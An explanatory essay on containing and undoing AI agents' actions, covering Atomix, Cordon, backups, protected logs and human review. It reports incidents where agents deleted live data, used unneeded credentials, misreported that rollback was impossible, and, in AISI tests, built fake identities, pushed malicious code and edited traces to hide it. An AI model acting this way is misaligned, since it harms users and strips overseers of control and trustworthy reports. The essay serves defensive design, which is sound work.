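STRATUS refuses actions that it can't undo, but a refund agent has to send payments and emails. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a system that holds such actions until the agent has finished a unit of work. Each tool gets an adapter, a short program that sits between the agent and the tool. The adapter identifies which records a call touches, what kind of action it is and how to undo it, if that is possible. For the refund agent, Atomix would work like this:

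1. **Record.** As the agent works, the adapters record everything it reads and does. Actions that Atomix can reverse, such as the database entry, take effect at once. Atomix holds the payment and the email, and tells the agent that they are queued.
2. **Seal.** When every call has returned, the harness declares the list of reads and actions complete. If anything tries to add to the list later, Atomix aborts the transaction.
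3. **Wait.** Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive.
4. **Commit or abort.** If nothing the agent read has changed in the meantime, and any extra check supplied by the shop passes, Atomix sends the payment and the email. Otherwise it drops them and reverses the database entry.

The waiting step matters when several agents share the same records. Suppose the customer asks one agent to cancel the whole $440 order and another to refund the $40 kettle. If both agents look up the order before either pays, the customer could receive $480.

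Atomix prevents this by numbering transactions in order. Say the cancellation is number 7 and the kettle refund is number 8. For each record *r*, the harness keeps a marker called a frontier, and raises it to 8 only when every transaction before number 8 that touches *r* has finished. A transaction with number *e* can commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*

for every record it has read or changed. The kettle refund therefore waits for the cancellation. By then the order has changed since the second agent read it, so Atomix drops the $40 payment and runs the refund again. This time, the agent sees that the shop has already refunded the whole order. Because each record has its own frontier, refunds on other orders don't have to wait.

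In a simulation where four agents changed the same orders, the agents made about five conflicting changes per run without Atomix's coordination and none with it. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but tasks then waited an average of 112 milliseconds.

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested recovery from faults, using GPT-4.1 on 30 simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a lost reply, far higher than a real shop should expect. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of tasks without leaving duplicate or unfinished actions behind. With six of the seven alternatives, it did so on between 0% and 7% of tasks.

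The remaining alternative, restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work, reached 53%. That is one task fewer than Atomix, a statistical tie. The two also tied in a larger comparison of 114 runs with a 10% fault rate. The gap between Atomix and the other methods was smaller elsewhere. On web tasks with GPT-5 and desktop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, a method combining locks, a log and rollback came within about ten percentage points of Atomix. The researchers wrote their own versions of the alternatives, so the results don't show how well any commercial product would do.

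Atomix's advantage over checkpoints is clearer for irreversible actions. In 500 trials, an agent tried to send an email that should not have gone out, for example because a later step failed or the agent had acted on outdated information.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

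In a matching set of trials where sending was correct, every method delivered all 500 emails, so Atomix didn't succeed simply by blocking everything. Two other methods also sent no emails wrongly, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

All the models in these tests, including GPT-4o-mini in some of the shared-order trials, date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models would probably complete more of the tasks. The email result should apply to any model, because the adapter holds back the email whatever the agent does.

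Atomix can't guarantee that several held actions all go through. It releases them one after another, so if a payment succeeds but the email service is down, the transaction is half finished. Atomix retries a few times, then stops and reports which actions took effect. No system of this kind can avoid the problem unless the outside services provide a way to do so, for instance by accepting a provisional request that the caller later confirms or cancels.

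The system also reports failed compensations. When the researchers made 30% of compensations fail and turned this reporting off, it recorded 36 of 600 transactions as clean even though some of their effects remained.

### Cordon: one check for the whole task

Some harmful tasks consist entirely of steps that look acceptable. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain an API key (a password for a program), summarises them, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Reading logs and notifying colleagues are normal parts of the job, but together they could send the key to everyone in the channel.

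Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction. It applies the agent's file changes to a separate copy, called shadow state, where only the agent can see them. Messages and other external effects go into an outbox, a list of actions waiting to be sent. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. In the example, the record links the log to the summary and the summary to the Slack message.

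Before anything leaves the outbox, Cordon checks all of this together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the organisation's rules. It can block the Slack message because the message derives from a log containing a secret, even if a filter looking for the exact key would find nothing. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and sends the messages; otherwise, it discards both.

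The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing methods, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 of these actions before they took effect, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect.

However, the researchers designed the workflows themselves, combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk that develop over a whole task, and wrote their own versions of the existing defences. The result shows that Cordon catches the kind of problem it was designed for, and that checks on single steps often miss it. It doesn't show what share of agents' mistakes Cordon would catch in ordinary use.

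Cordon didn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. On a sample of customer-service tasks, agents succeeded 90.0% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on a sample of command-line tasks they succeeded every time with or without it. Discarding a failed agent's changes took about 4 milliseconds, and the work could continue afterwards in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences, and the work couldn't continue in any of the trials. When Git's cleanup command was also used, the work could continue in 12 of 15.

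An outbox would let a judge see the complaint, the order, the payment and the draft email before the refund agent moved any money. Seeing all four would give the judge a better chance of catching the mismatch, which rules about secrets and permissions would miss.

### Wrong labels

Atomix holds an email only if the adapter identifies it as irreversible. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave emails the wrong label, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. They also tested several kinds of labelling mistake, with 200 trials of each:

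| Mistake in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Lists too many records | No errors |
| Lists too few records | 66 conflicting changes |
| Gives the wrong kind of action | 17 irreversible actions released |
| Gives no way to undo the action | 35 unwanted effects, with an alert |

Listing too many records is the safest mistake because it only makes other work wait unnecessarily. An organization could apply the same principle to kinds of action by holding any that nobody has labelled.

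Some actions are hard to label correctly because they can have effects that their names don't suggest. For example, marking an item as refunded, which looks like a reversible database change, will also notify the customer before anyone has approved the refund if the shop's software automatically emails customers whenever an entry changes.

Shell commands are harder still, since one command can do almost anything. Cordon runs each command on a copy of the workspace and records which files it changed. In one of the workflows, a setup note included an instruction for the agent to run a routine-looking helper command that secretly added data to a file controlling remote access to the machine. Cordon blocked the change because it checked what the command had done. This works for files, but a command that contacts an outside service can't run on a copy. Cordon therefore blocks network access for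 commands by default and allows only listed destinations when a tool needs network access.

### Planning on a placeholder

A held action can't return a real result. Atomix returns a message to the refund agent that the payment is queued, but the agent has no payment reference to put in the email and no confirmation that the payment service will accept the request. If the agent writes "we have sent your refund" and the service then rejects the payment, the email still waiting in the outbox will be wrong.

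The placeholder should at least be truthful. In experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues, agents completed fewer tasks after receiving a false message that a change had succeeded. "Queued, not yet sent" avoids that mistake, but the agent may still plan as if the payment were certain to go through.

Holding actions isn't practical for some tasks. An agent booking a trip needs to know which flight it has before it can choose hotel dates. Atomix therefore makes reservations immediately and cancels them if the trip falls through, although the hotel may charge a fee. If a service offers provisional bookings, the agent can get the service's actual response without making a final commitment.

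The shop can solve most of the problem by splitting the refund into two transactions. In the first, the agent proposes the refund, the harness checks it, and the payment goes out. In the second, the agent writes the email, using the actual reference. The payment can now go out without the email, but it is easier to help a customer in that position than one who was emailed about a refund and never received the money.

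Delaying an action also makes the customer wait longer, and a price or a hotel room may be gone by the time the action goes through. In Atomix, an agent that hangs can hold up later work on the same records until the harness stops waiting for it.

### Reads that leak or cost money

Staging systems usually let agents read freely, because reading seems to change nothing and the agent needs the answer to continue. But reading from an outside service also sends information to that service. If the refund agent searches the web for a customer's name and address, the search company receives them. Some lookups, such as paid credit reports, also incur a fee that a rollback can't recover.

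Information can also leak through the agent's own context. When Cordon's example agent reads a log containing an API key, the key becomes part of the model's input. If another company runs the model, that company receives the key at the next step. Cordon can keep the key out of the Slack message, but by then the key has already left the organisation. Preventing this requires controls that apply before the agent reads the log, such as removing secrets from logs, limiting which sites the agent can contact and setting a budget for paid lookups.

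### All three actions, all wrong

A transaction can take effect in full and still be wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 transactions that followed its rules but were invalid for the task, and it committed all 22. With a validity check added, it committed none. So Atomix enforces a good check if it has one, but someone has to write that check.

Atomicity can make a mistake harder to find. Without atomicity, if the refund agent picks the coffee machine by mistake and the payment fails, the database shows a refund that the payment service has no record of, and an employee may investigate. If everything commits, the database, the payment service and the email all show a $400 refund for the coffee machine, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

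## Can recovery be relied on when the agent is able to damage it?

An employee correcting a wrong refund needs the shop's log and an undamaged copy of its database. Tandem's designers could expect both to survive most faults, because a faulty processor might corrupt whatever it was writing but would not search for the backup. An agent with broad permissions can find and delete a backup, by mistake or because deleting it seems to help with the task.

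If one password gives the agent access to the live data, the log and the backup, a single wrong command can destroy all three. The agent's permissions are then a source of common-cause failure.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing the agent on Replit, a programming platform. Fortune (2025) reports, citing Lemkin's posts, that the agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to the live system. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty.

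Nothing stopped the commands because the freeze evidently left the agent with full access to the live database and relied on the model following an instruction. Lemkin also wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible, but the rollback worked and restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the agent could have wiped only test data.

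### Nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was working in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with its credentials.
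2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.
4. It sent a single deletion request. Railway's system asked for no confirmation, and the live data was gone in nine seconds.

PocketOS's backups disappeared too. Crane blames Railway for storing them in the same volume, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, though the payment service kept billing them.

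Railway's account, by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request and the token but differs on the backups. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, in addition to any that customers schedule. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway recovered all the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane has also said the data is back. Crane's and Railway's accounts are compatible if Crane means the scheduled backups and Railway recovered the data from the off-site ones, but Abdelwahab doesn't address whether the scheduled backups shared the volume.

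They also disagree about tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up process made an account-wide token the easiest choice. If PocketOS had created a token limited to the test environment, it would probably have prevented this deletion. However, the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, and Crane also wants to restrict what it can do. Without such restrictions, a token created to manage the live project's domains might also be able to delete the project's data.

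The off-site copy saved PocketOS because the agent's request didn't destroy it. Two other separations were missing, since the agent could read a token it didn't need and the deletion took effect immediately. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the API the agent used did not.

### A television series and a failed backup

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. Gil (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the claim came from unnamed sources, who alleged that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server.

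The broadcaster, TV4, denies this. According to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, the broadcaster's investigation found that a person had deleted the series by mistake and that no AI was involved. TV4's programme director said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors can cut the series again, but the premiere has moved from November 2026 to 2027.

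On this evidence, the case shouldn't count as an AI incident. It is still a useful warning, because a working backup would have made the edit easy to restore, no matter who deleted it. The only reliable way to check that a backup works is to restore from it before anyone needs it.

### A stranger's software project

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in which agents acted on people who were not involved in it. The agents had to solve hacking exercises in simulated networks, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so they had more freedom than agents in public products.

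AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 unsanctioned actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

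People outside AISI prevented the worst outcomes. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's staff learned of the problem when general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

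No agent broke out of its sandbox into AISI's other systems. AISI could have restored every test machine to its original state, but that wouldn't have removed the fake accounts from GitHub or unsent the messages that real people had received. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. This is compensation, and it can't return the time the maintainer spent dealing with invented people.

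Starting later agents in clean sandboxes also didn't isolate them from earlier runs. One agent had left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Runs that appeared separate from inside AISI therefore shared state on an outside service.

The agents' reasons are harder to establish. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within its scope, but agents also went beyond the scope in runs with correct instructions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

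AISI (2026) reports in its summary of this work, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so their behaviour outside a test may differ. In September, AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

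### Separate credentials

Both Replit's freeze and PocketOS's safety rules relied on the model to follow instructions. Crane concludes that a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, is only advisory, and that the services an agent uses must enforce the limits. The incidents support this. An agent that ignores or misinterprets a rule against deleting backups still can't delete them without a credential that allows it.

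The safest arrangement is a separate backup service that fetches copies using its own read-only access to the live data. If the agent's machine sends the copies instead, it needs a credential for the backup store, and an agent that finds this credential may be able to overwrite older copies. The backups should also be in a different account, because an account-wide token like PocketOS's might otherwise give access to both the live data and the backups.

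An off-site backup requires paying for a second set of storage, managing extra credentials and practising restores. Restoring also loses everything since the last copy. With a daily off-site backup that it could restore itself, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, rather than the three months it initially lost.

Old copies matter as well as recent ones. Railway's *Backups* describes keeping daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. Suppose an agent enters wrong prices and nobody notices for ten days. By then, every daily backup contains the wrong prices, and the newest clean copy is a weekly one made up to seven days before the mistake. After 89 days, no clean copy is left.

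The same principle applies to the agent's other credentials. The harness can store them outside the sandbox and attach them only to permitted calls, so the agent never sees a token it could use for something else. Someone has to write the list of permitted calls, and like any permission check, it will sometimes block a call the agent needs. AISI is making a similar trade-off with internet access, adding finer network controls while trying to keep its tests realistic.

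### Logs the agent can't edit

An agent that can edit the record of its actions can mislead anyone who tries to repair the damage, as the agent on GitHub tried to do. The harness should therefore write its own log outside the sandbox before each call goes out. The restore checker designed by Zheng, Song and colleagues depends on such a protected record.

A chain of fingerprints can make later edits visible. The harness computes a short code *h* for each entry from the entry itself and the previous code:

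*h*ₙ = hash(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Changing one log entry changes its code and every later code in the chain. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every code, so the harness has to store the latest code somewhere the agent can't reach.

Computing the codes takes almost no time. Keeping a complete log is a bigger burden because it takes up storage and collects passwords and customer data, so the organisation has to protect it and limit who can read it.

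Even an intact log may not show what a call did. The deletion request in the PocketOS case identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so it would have looked much the same for test data as for live data. A useful log would record which system the volume belonged to. If the agent runs a script, the harness also needs to record the script's network traffic, because the command that started it may reveal little about what the script does.

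### Forty-eight hours to change your mind

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and began delaying the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab has published a simplified version of the code, which marks a volume as scheduled for deletion and calculates when to delete it. The customer can cancel the deletion until then.

The delay has to cover every route to the data, since an agent may use one its developers never considered. The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay. The company pays for two more days of storage, and data that a customer has asked it to erase stays on its machines for longer. Deleting a live database still takes it out of service, although undoing the deletion can keep the outage short.

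A two-day delay before deletions become permanent may be too short. If an agent deletes an archive at 5 p.m. on Friday, it's gone for good at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office. A longer delay would help, but only with deletions. An agent that sets every customer's balance to zero hasn't deleted anything, so the database also needs to keep old versions of its entries.

Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. Typing the name would stop a careless person, but an agent that can look up the name can type it too. A text message is safer, as long as the agent can't read it.

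### Checking without the agent's help

Replit's agent reportedly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible when it wasn't. If he had believed it, the data would have been lost permanently. A recovery program should therefore ignore the agent's description of the damage. It can list the available backups, restore one to a separate machine, count the records and compare them with those in the live system and in outside services such as the payment provider.

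The program shouldn't rely on a dashboard either, because Railway's dashboard showed backups as unavailable when the company could still recover the data. The program needs to check the storage itself.

Agents' accounts of their own mistakes need similar caution. When Crane asked for an explanation, PocketOS's agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That is plausible and suggests checks worth making, but the model wrote it afterwards, in reply to an accusing question, and it may not describe what led to the deletion. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications can also make monitoring harder, because a monitor may accept an agent's claim that a target is simulated.

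An independent recovery program takes work to build because someone has to specify what a healthy database looks like and which outside records should match it. The program needs read access to the database and those records, which makes its own credentials valuable. It also has to run where the agent can't change it, or an agent that damages the data could disable the check too.

### Damage that matches the records

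These separations protect the shop's ability to recover, but someone still has to notice that it's needed. Suppose the refund agent overpays by $5 on each of 40 refunds a day. After 30 days, it has made 1,200 wrong payments and the shop has lost $6,000. As with the $400 refund for the coffee machine, the records all agree, and the backups contain the same wrong amounts.

Restoring a month-old copy would erase a month of genuine orders without recovering any money. The shop would do better to find all 1,200 refunds in the protected log and correct each one, but only after someone has compared a few of them with the customers' original complaints.

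Copying data is even harder to detect this way. If an agent sends the customer list to an outside server, the shop's own list is unchanged, so a comparison with the backup finds no difference. A network limit could block the transfer, or a traffic monitor could flag it, as AISI's did. If neither catches it, whoever runs the server will also have the customer list.

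## What do these designs change for the people who supervise agents?

An employee at the shop has to compare the agent's refunds with the customers' complaints, and without staging or rollback has to catch each mistake before the agent acts. Staging or rollback lets the shop move the review to a point where the employee has more information and fewer decisions to make.

### Three places for a review

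Suppose the agent handles 40 refunds a day and makes four tool calls for each: it looks up the order, marks an item as refunded, sends the payment and emails the customer.

| When the employee reviews | Decisions a day | What the employee sees | What the employee can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every tool call | 160 | One call, such as "send $400" | Every action |
| Once per refund, at commit | 40 | The complaint, the order, the database change, the payment and the draft email | The payment and the email |
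| Afterwards, for one refund in ten | 4 | The full record and any reply from the customer | Only repeats of the mistake |

In the last two cases, the shop can also restore the database entry.

People who review every call can still miss mistakes if they can't see the context. "Send $400" looks fine to someone who doesn't know that the complaint was about a kettle. To measure how much this matters, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject agents' requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file containing raw invoice rows.

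Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the call approved 43%, and those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log approved 32.5%. A fourth group, which saw the same facts as the third plus a sentence explaining what the action would do given the earlier steps, approved 24%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. More information also made people slightly more reluctant to approve legitimate requests. An employee who sees one bad refund in a hundred would probably be less alert than volunteers who saw one bad request in two.

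The volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to answer an ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the fullest explanation. At those speeds, the shop's employee would spend about 43 minutes a day on 160 separate prompts, or about 22 minutes on 40 reviews at commit. Reviewing at commit would take about half the time and show the employee much more.

Cordon's commit check works in a similar way. When Chen and colleagues ran it on their 45 risky workflows with every request approved, it needed one approval per workflow. The average task took 31 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 26. The test used preset approval policies, so it doesn't show how well people would judge the requests.

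If people check a long task only at the end, an early mistake can waste hours of work. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at selected points during the task, while seven preferred to confirm only at the end. The intermediate checks saved the most time when the agent went wrong early. A long task could therefore have several commits, each with its own review.

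### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

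An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making that check the default, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. The decline over a session is harder to explain by the low stakes, since they were just as low at the start.

More prompts could make the shop less safe if the same decline occurred there. Suppose ten of the day's 160 calls are large payments. An employee who sees only those ten might catch 17% of the bad ones. One who sees all 160 would reach most of the payments after the fiftieth prompt and might catch only 5%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. In that model, the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the agent's actions.

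Surveys also suggest that many users approve actions without reading them closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true share of careful readers may be lower.

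Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The rate was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't. Even among those who carefully check most or all of the agent's code, it was 61%. Approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be reasonable, but about a fifth of the developers often did the same for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files.

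Some prompts are also hard to judge when the user reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 problem reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, such as when it showed a command that runs a script but not what the script would do.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself improve supervision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds each supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action separately. Another set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the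 average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the first group. People in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the system asked, they often said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, people had approved 133.

People pay more attention to some decisions than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Many of the rejected plans may have been turned down for reasons unrelated to safety, but the rejections still show that users are reading the plans. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task, and only 34% when it is about to run a risky command. A review at commit suits this habit because the reviewer considers the task as a whole, for example by checking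 whether the refund matches the complaint.

### What a rollback destroys

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is useful only if someone can act on what they find, and a rollback can do more damage than the original mistake. Suppose an agent corrupts several thousand entries in a shop's order database at 10 a.m., and an employee notices at 3 p.m. If the shop receives 30 orders an hour, restoring the whole database to its state before 10 a.m. also erases the 150 orders placed since then, leaving the shop with no record of what to send customers who have already paid.

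The right to order a rollback should depend on whose work it would remove. A harness can discard an agent's staged changes without human approval, because nobody else has relied on them. The employee who supervises refunds should be able to stop the agent and correct a single refund. But restoring a shared database should require approval from the person responsible for all its data, who first needs a list of the later changes the restore would remove.

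People make mistakes during recovery too, and administration caused the largest share of the Tandem outages that Gray studied. Brown and Patterson, in *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, point out that automation leaves people with the rarest and most obscure problems, which they are most likely to get wrong. An employee who has never restored the database shouldn't have to learn how during an emergency. Saving the current state before a rollback also lets people undo the rollback if it was a mistake.

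### Rewind, repair, replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, developed a way to undo a mistake without losing the work that came after it. They built it for an email server. If an administrator sets up a spam filter wrongly and the server starts discarding genuine mail, the administrator can recover in three steps:

1. Rewind: the system restores everything on the server to a moment before the mistake.
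2. Repair: the administrator corrects the filter, or changes anything else that needs fixing.
3. Replay: the system repeats every delivery and user action since that moment, this time with the correct filter.

The replay works because a separate program in front of the server records each user's request, such as "delete this message", before the server processes it. The record therefore doesn't contain the server's mistakes.

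Sometimes the replay changes something a user has already seen. If a message the user read no longer appears, the system puts a note in the mailbox explaining why. If the replay changes the content of a message the user read and then deleted, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again. The server also waits, typically four hours, before telling a sender that delivery has finally failed, so an administrator has time to fix a wrong setting.

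In tests with 10,000 simulated users, recording added at most about half a second to a typical session, and a 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of records. Replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as requests arrived during peak load, so repeating ten hours of busy traffic would take more than seven hours.

For the shop, this would mean restoring the database to 10 a.m., correcting the agent's instructions and processing the day's orders again, without losing the 150 genuine ones. But several of Brown and Patterson's assumptions don't hold when an agent did the work.

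These designs depend on the record capturing what people wanted. If the agent misreads a customer's message, a log of its tool calls will contain the misreading, so the shop has to record the original message instead and have the agent read it again.

Rerunning an agent's work can introduce new mistakes, because the agent may handle the same message differently the second time. If it misread one of a shop's 40 complaints and the shop reruns all of them, a 5% error rate would produce about two new mistakes among the 39 it had handled correctly. The shop should keep the decisions that nobody disputes and rerun only the wrong one.

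Their design also needs every request to pass through a narrow, well-defined interface. For email, 13 types of request covered the most common functions. An agent that can run any shell command has no such list, and a program that records its commands may be unable to determine which are safe to repeat.

Finally, an apology in the mailbox is usually enough when an email disappears, but it doesn't recover a lost $400. Brown and Patterson chose not to address how to unsend email that has already left the server.

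### Does undo make people careless?

Easy undo could justify giving agents more freedom. If the shop can reverse a database change in seconds, an employee gains little by approving it in advance. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 34 of 175 answers (19%) mentioned limiting or undoing the damage from mistakes, while 66% mentioned reliability. Salerno and colleagues found that people consider whether they can undo an action when deciding whether to allow it.

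People who expect to be able to undo a mistake may check less and grant more permissions. Three of the 18 practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention to requests when the agent works in a controlled environment. That is sensible if the environment contains the damage, but the data-loss incidents show that an agent may have access its users don't know about. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. This is only a correlation, and the survey didn't test whether the ability to undo mistakes was the cause.

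Brown and Patterson left open how their undo tool would affect administrators' behaviour. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested the tool with human participants and reported benefits for dependability and some weaknesses. That supports the view that undo helps people recover. A stronger test of the objection would give some people a rollback button and others none, then compare the permissions they grant. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with AI agents.

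A simple calculation shows how much extra carelessness the shop could afford. Let *r* be the share of a typical mistake's harm that undo removes, and let *k* be the factor by which mistakes increase because people check less or allow more. The total harm is then *k*(1 − *r*) times what it was without undo, so undo still reduces harm as long as

*k* < 1 / (1 − *r*).

If undo removes 90% of the harm, mistakes could become almost ten times as common before the shop was worse off. If only half of the overpaid money comes back, mistakes could only double. So the shop can give the agent a lot of freedom to edit the database, but it should be much more careful with payments. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether and how an action can be undone, which would help employees avoid relying on a rollback that doesn't cover the payment.

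### Laws and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, which developers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

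These requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Neither article explicitly requires a way to undo what a system has done, although the phrase "a safe state" should rule out a stop that leaves a refund half finished.

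*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, addresses rollback more directly. It proposes shared systems outside the agents, including ones that can void or reverse an agent's actions. A participating payment service could cancel a mistaken transfer, which the shop's harness can't do alone.

Government guidance from 2026 also emphasises reversibility. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States and partner countries, advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

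Partnership on AI lists financial transactions and sent messages among irreversible actions. If the shop required approval before each of these actions, its employee would have 80 decisions a day, two for every refund. Holding both actions until commit would reduce that to 40, one for every refund, and the employee would see the complaint each time.
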